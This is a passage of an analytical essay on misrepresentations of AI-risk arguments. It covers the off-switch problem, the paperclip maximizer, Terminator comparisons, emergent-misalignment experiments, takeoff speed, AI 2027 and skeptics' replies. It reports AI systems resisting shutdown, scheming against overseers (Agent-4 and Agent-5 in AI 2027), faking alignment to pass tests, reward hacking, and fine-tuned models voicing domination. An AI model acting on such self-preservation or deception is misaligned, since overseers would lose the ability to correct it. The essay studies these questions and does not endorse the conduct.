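LeCun's remedy works in the toy problem. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* whenever the robot disables someone, pressing earns 1 − *c*, and the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If they have a probability *r* of stopping a robot that attacks them, pressing earns 1 − *r*, and the robot gains by pressing only if *p* is greater than *r*. Russell objected that this was a different problem from the one he had set. LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to avoid shutdown once the coffee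 has arrived, though this doesn't apply to a goal with no end point.

By this stage they were arguing about whether designers will get the penalties right. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought that there were too many caveats to write into an objective, and that companies would want to make money from AI before it was safe enough. LeCun expected designers to add new terms as problems appeared, as his employer, Facebook, had done when it stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this made his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example supports both of them, since Facebook chose a bad objective and later corrected it. But Facebook's software did nothing to prevent the correction, and Russell worries about systems that would.

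LeCun also made a better argument from the orangutans that he and Zador had mentioned in the article. He asked why these clever, solitary animals don't show a drive to dominate if almost any goal would give rise to one. They are some evidence that a fairly intelligent creature can lack the drive, and so that engineers might be able to build a machine without it. We can learn much less from them about whether current training methods will produce such a machine.

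The Scientific American article contains none of this apart from a mention of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people. It attributes the fear of power-hungry robots to "people", and since many people do have that fear, it isn't a hollow man. But the article concludes that even in the worst case the robots "will remain under our command". That conclusion also covers Russell's robot, which needs no instinct to cause trouble, so the article treats a weak man as if it were the whole case. LeCun's argument about safeguards does answer Russell's, so if the article included Russell's argument, LeCun would need different reasons but could still reach the same conclusion.

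### The paperclip maximizer

In the two short passages of Bostrom's 2003 paper that describe the paperclip maximizer, nobody orders the machine to make paperclips, although it later became the most famous example of an AI that follows orders too literally. In the first passage, part of a list of ways a superintelligence might differ from people, Bostrom suggests that its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second, which is about risks, he imagines that well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

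Two sentences later, Bostrom warns us to "be careful about what we wish for", since a superintelligence might grant it. By then he is discussing a subtler danger, a false utopia that has lost things essential to human flourishing, and the warning fits that danger better than it fits the paperclip example. But readers can easily join the two passages and take the paperclip story to be about a wish, in which someone asks for paperclips and gets far too many.

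*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, credits the idea to Yudkowsky and notes that many readers took it to be about an AI told to make paperclips. According to Yudkowsky, he meant it to show that people might try to give an AI one goal, but its internal processes might settle on another that looks arbitrary to us.

Yudkowsky's earliest known message about paperclips, on the Extropians mailing list, dates from March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, so the dates don't settle who thought of the example first. In the message, Yudkowsky mentions a hostile intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" only in passing and doesn't explain how it acquired that goal. His explanation came years later and may well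 be what he had in mind all along, but Bostrom's version has a different lesson, that the designers are at fault.

Both men describe a machine that acquires its goal while people are building it. In the popular story, people finish building an otherwise sensible machine and then give it the goal as an instruction. The timing matters because a finished superintelligence could presumably work out what the instruction meant.

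### Understanding a wish and sharing it

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and a skeptic, made that objection in a public Munk debate on AI risk in 2023. In her example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it decides to eliminate humans because they are the source of carbon emissions. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her as calling this "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence". She argued that a machine smarter than humans in all respects would have enough common sense to know why people had made the request. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she had made a similar point in an earlier podcast debate with Russell, contending that a machine that couldn't grasp what we mean by incomplete instructions wouldn't deserve to be called "truly intelligent".

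Mitchell is criticizing a story that alarmed writers do tell beginners. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?*, an introductory page that warns about AI risk, gives the example of an AI instructed to eradicate cancer. The AI kills every living thing, since any of them might develop cancer. Just before the example, the page makes the technical point that an AI will follow "the programming it actually has". The next sentence describes the programming as an instruction, and soon afterwards the page calls it "a very specific command".

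The same page also gives the standard reply, that a superintelligence could work out what people want without caring about it, just as a burglar knows that the householder wants to keep the silver. In Mitchell's example, the AI would know that nobody wanted extinction but would cause it anyway because it was pursuing something else. This reply requires a reason to think that the AI's goal differs from doing what people mean, because an AI that did have that goal would mostly need to understand them.

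Richard Loosemore, who seems to have coined the phrase "dumb superintelligence", made a sharper objection than the claim that an AI too stupid to understand us would be too stupid to hurt us. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make humans happy, and which drugs everyone while they protest that this would not make them happy. If it can't see the contradiction, he asked, why should anyone expect it to reason brilliantly when people try to unplug it?

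This is a serious problem for a story about a machine that is trying to make people happy and fails to notice their protests. It's a weaker objection to a machine whose training gave it a measurable stand-in for happiness as its goal. That machine could understand the protests and give them no weight without contradicting itself. Literalism of this kind does occur. The simulated claw earned its reward by only appearing to grasp a ball, but it didn't understand what its trainers wanted, so it wasn't disregarding their wishes.

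Yudkowsky complains of a related misreading in a preface to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He says people cite the essay as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once expected superintelligent machines to have great difficulty understanding human values. He calls that obviously false. The essay is about how complicated human values are, and he says this matters for what an AI would have to *want*. If that is right, a chatbot's ability to discuss ethics sensibly doesn't refute him.

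An AI's understanding still matters to the wider argument, however. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* explains that earlier researchers expected an AI might improve suddenly and unpredictably. Designers would then have to set its goals before it understood anything, so its later understanding would come too late to help. Today's networks learn more gradually. Developers can pause training once a model has a usable concept of something like human flourishing, then try to direct its motives toward that concept. Training on human ratings already works somewhat like this, because a limited number of judgments can steer a model toward ideas it has already learned. The essay warns that this would align the model only loosely, and that further learning might undo the alignment. Mitchell is still wrong if she thinks that understanding guarantees good behavior, but the standard reply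 understates how useful understanding is.

### Is it like *The Terminator*?

People who worry about AI often reject any comparison with films. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator*, and she mocked stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In 2018 the podcaster Sam Harris, talking to Yudkowsky, called the idea that AIs will become "spontaneously malicious" a straw man. In March 2022 skluug, a pseudonymous writer who quotes them both, replied that they had the film wrong.

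Skynet acts to protect itself, not out of hatred. In the first *Terminator* film, a character explains that it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on its crew after they discuss disconnecting it, which would put its mission at risk. Russell's coffee robot has the same motives. If skluug is right, critics who objected to a straw man about AI had themselves misrepresented *The Terminator*.

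skluug reduces the case for concern to two claims: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Both are in the film. Someone who hears that the risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then hears that machines might exterminate humanity, will reasonably wonder whether the speaker is hiding something. Yglesias agreed and suggested a way of putting it in conversation: no androids with shotguns, but a defense system that is supposed to plan against threats and decides that humanity is the threat.

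This answers several objections. Butterick's "Skynet fallacy" objection is that an AI would be unlikely to waste resources on humanoid soldiers when cheaper weapons exist. Yglesias quotes a BBC article that pointed out that AI was a long way from being able to control a body. Both points about the androids are reasonable, but Skynet kills mostly with nuclear missiles.

People who try to distance AI risk from *The Terminator* can introduce new errors. The Vox journalist Dylan Matthews used scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano in an article on why an AI disaster wouldn't look like the film. In one, AI systems seek "influence". Matthews took this to mean persuasion. Christiano later confirmed that he had meant control over resources in general, including the military, so the scenario is closer to the film than the article suggested.

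The comparison still has limits, and skluug admits some of them. The film is mostly about time travel, and its humans and machines fight on roughly equal terms, whereas people would stand little chance against a superintelligence. skluug also claimed that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views together represented the field fairly well. That was more plausible in 2022 than after *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes people losing control of their economies and governments without any machine deciding to attack them. A skeptic who calls the fear of Skynet unrealistic is therefore addressing something close to Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's argument, but not the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. skluug, who disclaims any relevant expertise, gives a reason to expect that denying the resemblance misleads audiences but does not test whether it does.

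### Emergent misalignment

The technical literature supported Piper and Harris when they dismissed malice, but a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues complicates their case. They fine-tuned a language model, meaning they took an already trained model and trained it further, on a small set of examples of computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, some of which advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

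*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that only 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and only 6 percent of answers to a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the model responded to the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

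One explanation is that a language model learns many personas, or characters it can write as, from its training text, and that bad examples strengthen the nasty ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four openly available models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1 percent after fine-tuning on good advice. The researchers then looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable themes, and amplified them one at a time in models fine-tuned only on good advice. In one model, amplifying a feature linked to users' attempts to switch a chatbot into an "evil" mode raised the share of misaligned answers to 62 percent. In another, amplifying a different feature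 produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

To find out where such features come from, they searched a million web documents for text that activated them and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. This exposes a gap in LeCun and Zador's argument. A language model has no evolutionary past, but it learns from text written by people who do, and some of that text is about wanting to rule the world. The link is incomplete, because fine-tuning on the stories themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material did.

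Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how similar 822 test questions were to the harmful training examples, based on the original model's internal activity. The less similar a question was, the less evil the answer after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. They found no such pattern when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character. Switching the training data's format between advice and code while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by about half on average.

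These results limit the persona account but don't refute it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that blocking a particular pattern of activity during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and that adding the pattern to an untouched model caused broad misalignment. But that experiment used published test models from a family that other researchers had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Li and colleagues also found shared patterns among models trained on advice, but almost none between those models and models trained on insecure code. A villainous persona may therefore explain some cases but not others.

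Harris's phrase "spontaneously malicious" no longer describes only AI in films, because developers can unintentionally produce a model that talks like a villain. This can happen when they train a model on bad advice, but *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also cites cases in which emergent misalignment followed from reward hacking, where a model learns to cheat on the way its trainers score it, and even from rewards with no harmful content. But writing threats in answer to a question does not show that a model pursues domination as a lasting goal, and the experiments can be explained without assuming that it is conscious or feels hatred.

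A model can also behave harmfully without describing itself as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data and asked the resulting versions to assess themselves. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified themselves as aligned AI systems.

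## Unlimited intelligence and overnight takeover

A language model that writes threats can't endanger humanity unless it is also very capable and people fail to stop it. Popular accounts often exaggerate both conditions by describing a machine that knows everything and takes over within hours or days, before anyone can react. Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that disaster scenarios assume people could design an "omniscient and omnipotent" AI. He objected that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute.

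### Good's explosion and the dispute over its speed

Both exaggerations go back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that this machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

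Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine sets a very high standard, but only relative to people, so a machine could meet it and still be ignorant of a great deal. The passage also gives no timescale. Designing a better machine might take an afternoon or ten years, and the improvement might be large or tiny. Gizmodo nevertheless called the passage "a simple and elegant proof", although Good titled his paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".

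In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project would leap far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected this to happen over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson thought AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, but he expected many competing teams to share and trade their improvements, so that no single project would leave the rest behind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later restated the question as how much further improvement an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself, which he called an open problem.

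Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Many people now call a takeoff of one year fast, so a reader who knows Bostrom's terms may think a writer means days or less when the writer means a year. Takeoff is also different from takeover. An AI could become superintelligent in a week and then spend years gaining power, or it could take years to become superintelligent and then gain power in a week.

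Arguments for AI catastrophe differ in how much speed and ability they require. Neither Joseph Carlsmith's version nor gradual disempowerment depends on a fast takeoff or on a single machine that excels at everything. The argument for a takeover within days requires much more, because one system has to get so far ahead that nobody can resist it, and do so before anyone intervenes. Even that system only has to be much more capable than its opponents, so proving that no machine can be omniscient would not refute any of these arguments.

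### Weeks or years

Two opposing effects determine how quickly AI could improve itself. Better AI does research faster, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Suppose an AI has taken over all the research at an AI company, and its first doubling in research ability takes 30 days. Each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes *w* times as much work as the one before, it lasts *w*/2 times as long. The table shows how long ten doublings would take, which would make the AI about a thousand times better at research. The last column assumes that no doubling can take less than a week, because the company has to run experiments and train the new model.

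| Work per doubling, compared with the one before (*w*) | Time for ten doublings | Time with a one-week minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 60 days | 102 days |
| 1.6 times | 134 days | 140 days |
| 2 times | 300 days | 300 days |
| 2.5 times | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 times | 9.3 years | 9.3 years |

In the top row without the minimum, the last five doublings take less than two days in total. An overnight takeoff needs a burst like that, and a one-week minimum prevents it. The minimum hardly matters in the second row and makes no difference in the rows below, where takeoff lasts ten months or nine years depending on *w*. Good's argument is compatible with every row.

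### The "AI 2027" scenario

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who also wrote the essay on weak men. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, mostly month by month, and has two endings.

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI in March 2027 that codes better than its best engineers. By August an AI surpasses people at all AI research, and by December one surpasses the best human at every cognitive task. The move from superhuman coding to superintelligence therefore takes nine months, which is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. AI 2027 says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than this.

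In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs in September 2027 that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo, Congress issues subpoenas, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the system. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by being useful. AI 2027 calls December 2027 "probably the last month" in which people could plausibly have kept control. Humans go extinct in mid-2030, when a later AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, people solve the technical problem and stay in charge, although a co-author told Lawfare that "people" here means the committee.

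Even the race ending of "AI 2027" contains no overnight coup. Agent-5 could try one in December 2027, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. "AI 2027" also does not claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

AI 2027 also includes limits on research speed. When OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because writing code is only part of the work. Later, 300,000 copies of a better system think at about 50 times human speed, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits them to improving algorithms about 50 times as fast as without AI. A separate calculation supposes that AI makes research 100 times faster. A cost that used to halve every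 year would then halve every 3.65 days, but researchers would run into diminishing returns or physical limits after five to ten halvings, or 18 to 37 days. The scenario therefore already includes Pinker's point about testing ideas against reality, and a critic would have to argue that the delay would be longer than it assumes.

The later chapters depend much more on extraordinary AI ability. By 2028 Agent-5 is far beyond human geniuses in every field and directing a robot economy that doubles in less than a year. A skeptic can reasonably find this implausible, but the people in the story have already lost control by then, so the objection weakens the account of extinction in 2030 more than the account of 2027.

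### How it became "doom in 2027"

The authors considered the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) the most likely event in 2027, but still less likely than not. *AI 2027* defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, was 2027, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50 percent chance of having arrived, were later. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The mode and median can differ by several years. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in each year after that, the mode is 2027 but the median falls in 2030.

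*AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, published by the magazine Inc in January 2026, said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and was now going back on it. In Kokotajlo's scenario, OpenBrain's staff are trying to train an AI to be honest in April 2027. Extinction comes more than three years later, and only in one of the two endings. A critic who cites Inc's version as a failed prediction is attacking a straw man, because Kokotajlo never made that prediction.

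Other newspapers made a less obvious mistake. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reply from the group behind the scenario, lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror that compared the old *mode* with a new forecast based on *median* assumptions. This made the change look larger than it was. Some of the figures weren't Kokotajlo's, because the group's website displayed Lifland's assumptions by default. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to December 2030.

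*AI 2027* made these mistakes easy. It has a year in its title, calls its story a "best guess", and had no note about modes and medians in its introduction until November 2025. Its authors admitted in their reply that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently. Alexander was more careful at publication, adding in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it might be 2028 instead. Lifland said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a detailed story is useful even if that story is unlikely.

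Some short descriptions are fairer. Axios' *First look* (2026), about the group's later proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, calls *AI 2027* a report "predicting dire outcomes". That leaves out the hopeful ending, but the authors say they wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. A critic can therefore attack them for taking extinction around 2030 seriously, without misrepresenting their view.

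Not everyone who worries about AI shares their dates. Redwood Research works on AI safety, and its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6 percent.

### What the 2026 evidence says about speed

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

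Then the forecasts began to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

The biggest change followed a November report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had spent eleven weeks interviewing the company's staff and studying its internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that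 *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They now expect an AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and give AGI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

At a speedup of 1.7 times, a year's progress takes about seven months. That is a large change, but far from an overnight takeoff. The figure is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main benchmark measure gave an overall acceleration of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

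The report has more information about the current speed than about *w*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes it as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far. They could still appear. One possible limit comes up in a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. If half of a team's time went to work other than coding, and nothing could speed up that half, even instant coding would at most double the team's output. The AI Futures Project's August update also changed its forecasting model to include the time needed to train new AI models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. One simple model among the methods Lifland and colleagues tried in November predicts superintelligence in about a year, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

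News about the report made it easy to confuse *soon* with *sudden*. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for Defense One that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027, and the article's summary mentioned a potential "runaway loop". But the arrival date doesn't determine the speed of takeoff, since superintelligence could arrive next year after a two-year takeoff or in 2050 after a two-day one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes when an AI gains a given ability, when people can no longer change the outcome, when AIs are visibly in charge and when everyone is dead. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that people will pass the point of no return in 2027. He also reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. "Doom in 2027" is therefore closer to what some serious people fear now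 than it was to *AI 2027* when that was published.

However, faster research is not itself a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### When it is fair to attack the sudden version

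Sudden takeover is a real position, not a hollow man. Yudkowsky defended a leap within weeks or hours, and Bostrom treated a fast takeoff as a serious possibility. Clara Collier reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as taking a similar view. A skeptic who names these authors and replies that experiments, training runs and factories take time is engaging with their argument. If the reply works, it defeats an important version of the argument.

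A skeptic who uses the same reply to conclude that AI poses no serious risk of catastrophe is attacking a weak man. The reply does not address Carlsmith's argument and barely addresses *AI 2027*. In that scenario, OpenBrain's staff get a warning and have time to act on it, but they carry on because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A skeptic has to explain why real companies and governments would make better use of the time.

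Alarmed writers also have to be consistent about how fast they think takeoff will be. The claims that there will be no warning and that humanity will get only one try are much easier to defend if takeoff is sudden. A writer who answers doubts about speed by saying that takeoff might last years can't then assume that nobody will see trouble coming, and needs another reason to expect people to fail, such as the competition and ambiguous evidence in *AI 2027*.

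## What skeptics argue and how alarmed writers retell it

In the strongest published skeptical arguments, skeptics accept that AI will keep improving but deny that catastrophe follows or that anyone has shown it to be likely.

### Gaps in the basic argument

Grace outlines the basic argument in three parts: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, achieving those goals would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and the systems could take control of the future. Most of her objections are that the argument identifies a pressure toward disaster whose strength nobody has measured.

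Systems can be goal-directed to different degrees. A thermostat pursues a goal in a minimal sense, while a system that always did whatever best served its goal would have a reason to seize anything useful. Grace agrees that most systems of the second kind would be dangerous, but she doubts that customers will want one. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways, and an AI with harmful side effects is a worse product. She imagines an AI that makes plans and forecasts for Walmart but never builds nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because it wasn't designed to behave like that.

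Values also differ by degree. An AI that learns from human examples will end up with values somewhat different from ours, but people's values differ too, so the match doesn't have to be exact. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future in which a single perfect moment repeats forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks human, yet AI trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real values could differ from ours by any amount.

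On power, Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because his society has accumulated so many discoveries. An AI somewhat cleverer than any one person therefore won't necessarily outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. This is a good reply to stories about one clever machine, but it is less effective against scenarios like *AI 2027*, in which a company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI. Grace allows for this, and says the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals.

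Even a capable AI might not find a takeover worthwhile. Grace writes that controlling the universe would help her find romance but is so hard that the plan is laughable. A takeover would be easier for an AI than for her, but the argument for catastrophe requires it to be so much easier that it becomes the best way to achieve most goals.

She also points out that a feedback loop can run at any speed. David Thorstad, who doubts that AI will seek power, makes a related objection to the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as research advances. METR's recent work on Anthropic provides some of the measurement Grace found missing.

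Some of her argument looks weaker now than it did in 2022. She suggested that if economic pressure toward goal-directed AI were weak, demand would be mostly for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of the time, which turn an input into an output without pursuing any goal. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out programming work. But an agent that finishes a programming task is still very different from one that pursues a goal at any cost, so her distinction holds up better than her account of demand. She also suggested that if AI learns values easily, "we basically get what we trained for". The insecure-code experiment is a counterexample, though a limited one, since the researchers deliberately chose bad training data.

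Grace doesn't claim that any one gap refutes the argument. Suppose a reader thinks each of four gaps has an independent 40 percent chance of preventing disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.6 to the fourth power, or about 13 percent. This roughly matches Grace's conclusion that the risk is a reasonable concern, but that she can't see how anyone could find catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

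### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued a more positive thesis in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society.

Some skeptics expect AI's effects to take decades, because the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not from inventing it. Companies first have to turn an invention into products, and then people have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

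Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They disagree with alarmed researchers about whether anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power. The alarmed researchers doubt it, so they try to give such a system safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power by giving it access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

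They also expect ordinary testing to catch misaligned systems. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This is a good answer to worries about a machine that fails visibly, but a deceptive system, which behaves well until it has enough power, would pass the same tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and say that testers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals. But they add that how much this helps depends on how much people invest in methods for examining them, which makes this the least secure step in their case.

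"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the matter. The essay leaves military AI out of its analysis, so nobody can fairly cite it as reassurance about weapons.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals rarely use advanced AI to predict sepsis, for example, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this figure shows how many doctors have used ChatGPT, not how much they use it. The AI Futures Project thinks hours of use are a poor measure of influence, since an official could get a tariff policy from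 a chatbot in one session.

The group's better point is that AI companies can adopt their own AI immediately. If the danger begins inside those companies, slow adoption by hospitals and factories won't prevent it. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research supports the claim about immediate adoption. But the finding also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that automation of AI research would increase gradually, so it doesn't show which side is right.

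Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that human performance isn't a fixed limit, because forecasters have improved greatly since the 1980s. If the predictions fail, that will undermine the claim that AI can't far surpass people who have AI tools, but it won't show that factories and hospitals adopt AI quickly.

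*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a non sequitur, namely that because AI's effects arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. That would be a bad deduction, but they present the similarity to past technologies as an assumption to make "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary", so a critic has to supply such evidence.

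### Human frailty and checkpoints

Other skeptical arguments circulate mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, where nobody sets out the premises. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed three of them. One is the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Another, the argument from human frailty, runs roughly as follows:

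1. AI poses an existential risk only through human frailty, meaning people's limits in knowledge, judgment and character.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have other good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues object that the conclusion doesn't follow, because people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter. That seems right, since investigators would still need to know how planes fail even if human error contributed to every crash. Swoboda and colleagues also think the first premise is either doubtful or empty. It is doubtful because researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If a defender calls this frailty too, then every harm from technology involves frailty, and the premise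 adds no information.

The reconstructed argument is stronger than much of what its sources said. The roboticist Noel Sharkey blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype" for AI's dangers, which doesn't commit him to the first premise. Another source, Geoffrey Hinton, has himself warned of existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues say they aren't attributing the full argument to anyone. Their method is fair, but anyone who cites the paper to refute Sharkey would be attacking a straw man.

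According to the checkpoints argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had made several avoidable choices: building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, letting it reach weapons of mass destruction and failing to switch it off. Steven Pinker's short version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips.

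Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints rest on too low an estimate of a superintelligence, which could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide backups of itself. This doesn't fully answer Richards, because an AI that got rich from trading would still need people to run chip factories until robots could do it. But it could control the people it needed, as rulers throughout history have done.

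The earliest checkpoint is the most promising, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will recognize a dangerous system in time or agree not to build it. As evidence, they mention that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. The companies' response to one appeal, at a time when the danger seemed remote to many of them, doesn't show that they would never pause.

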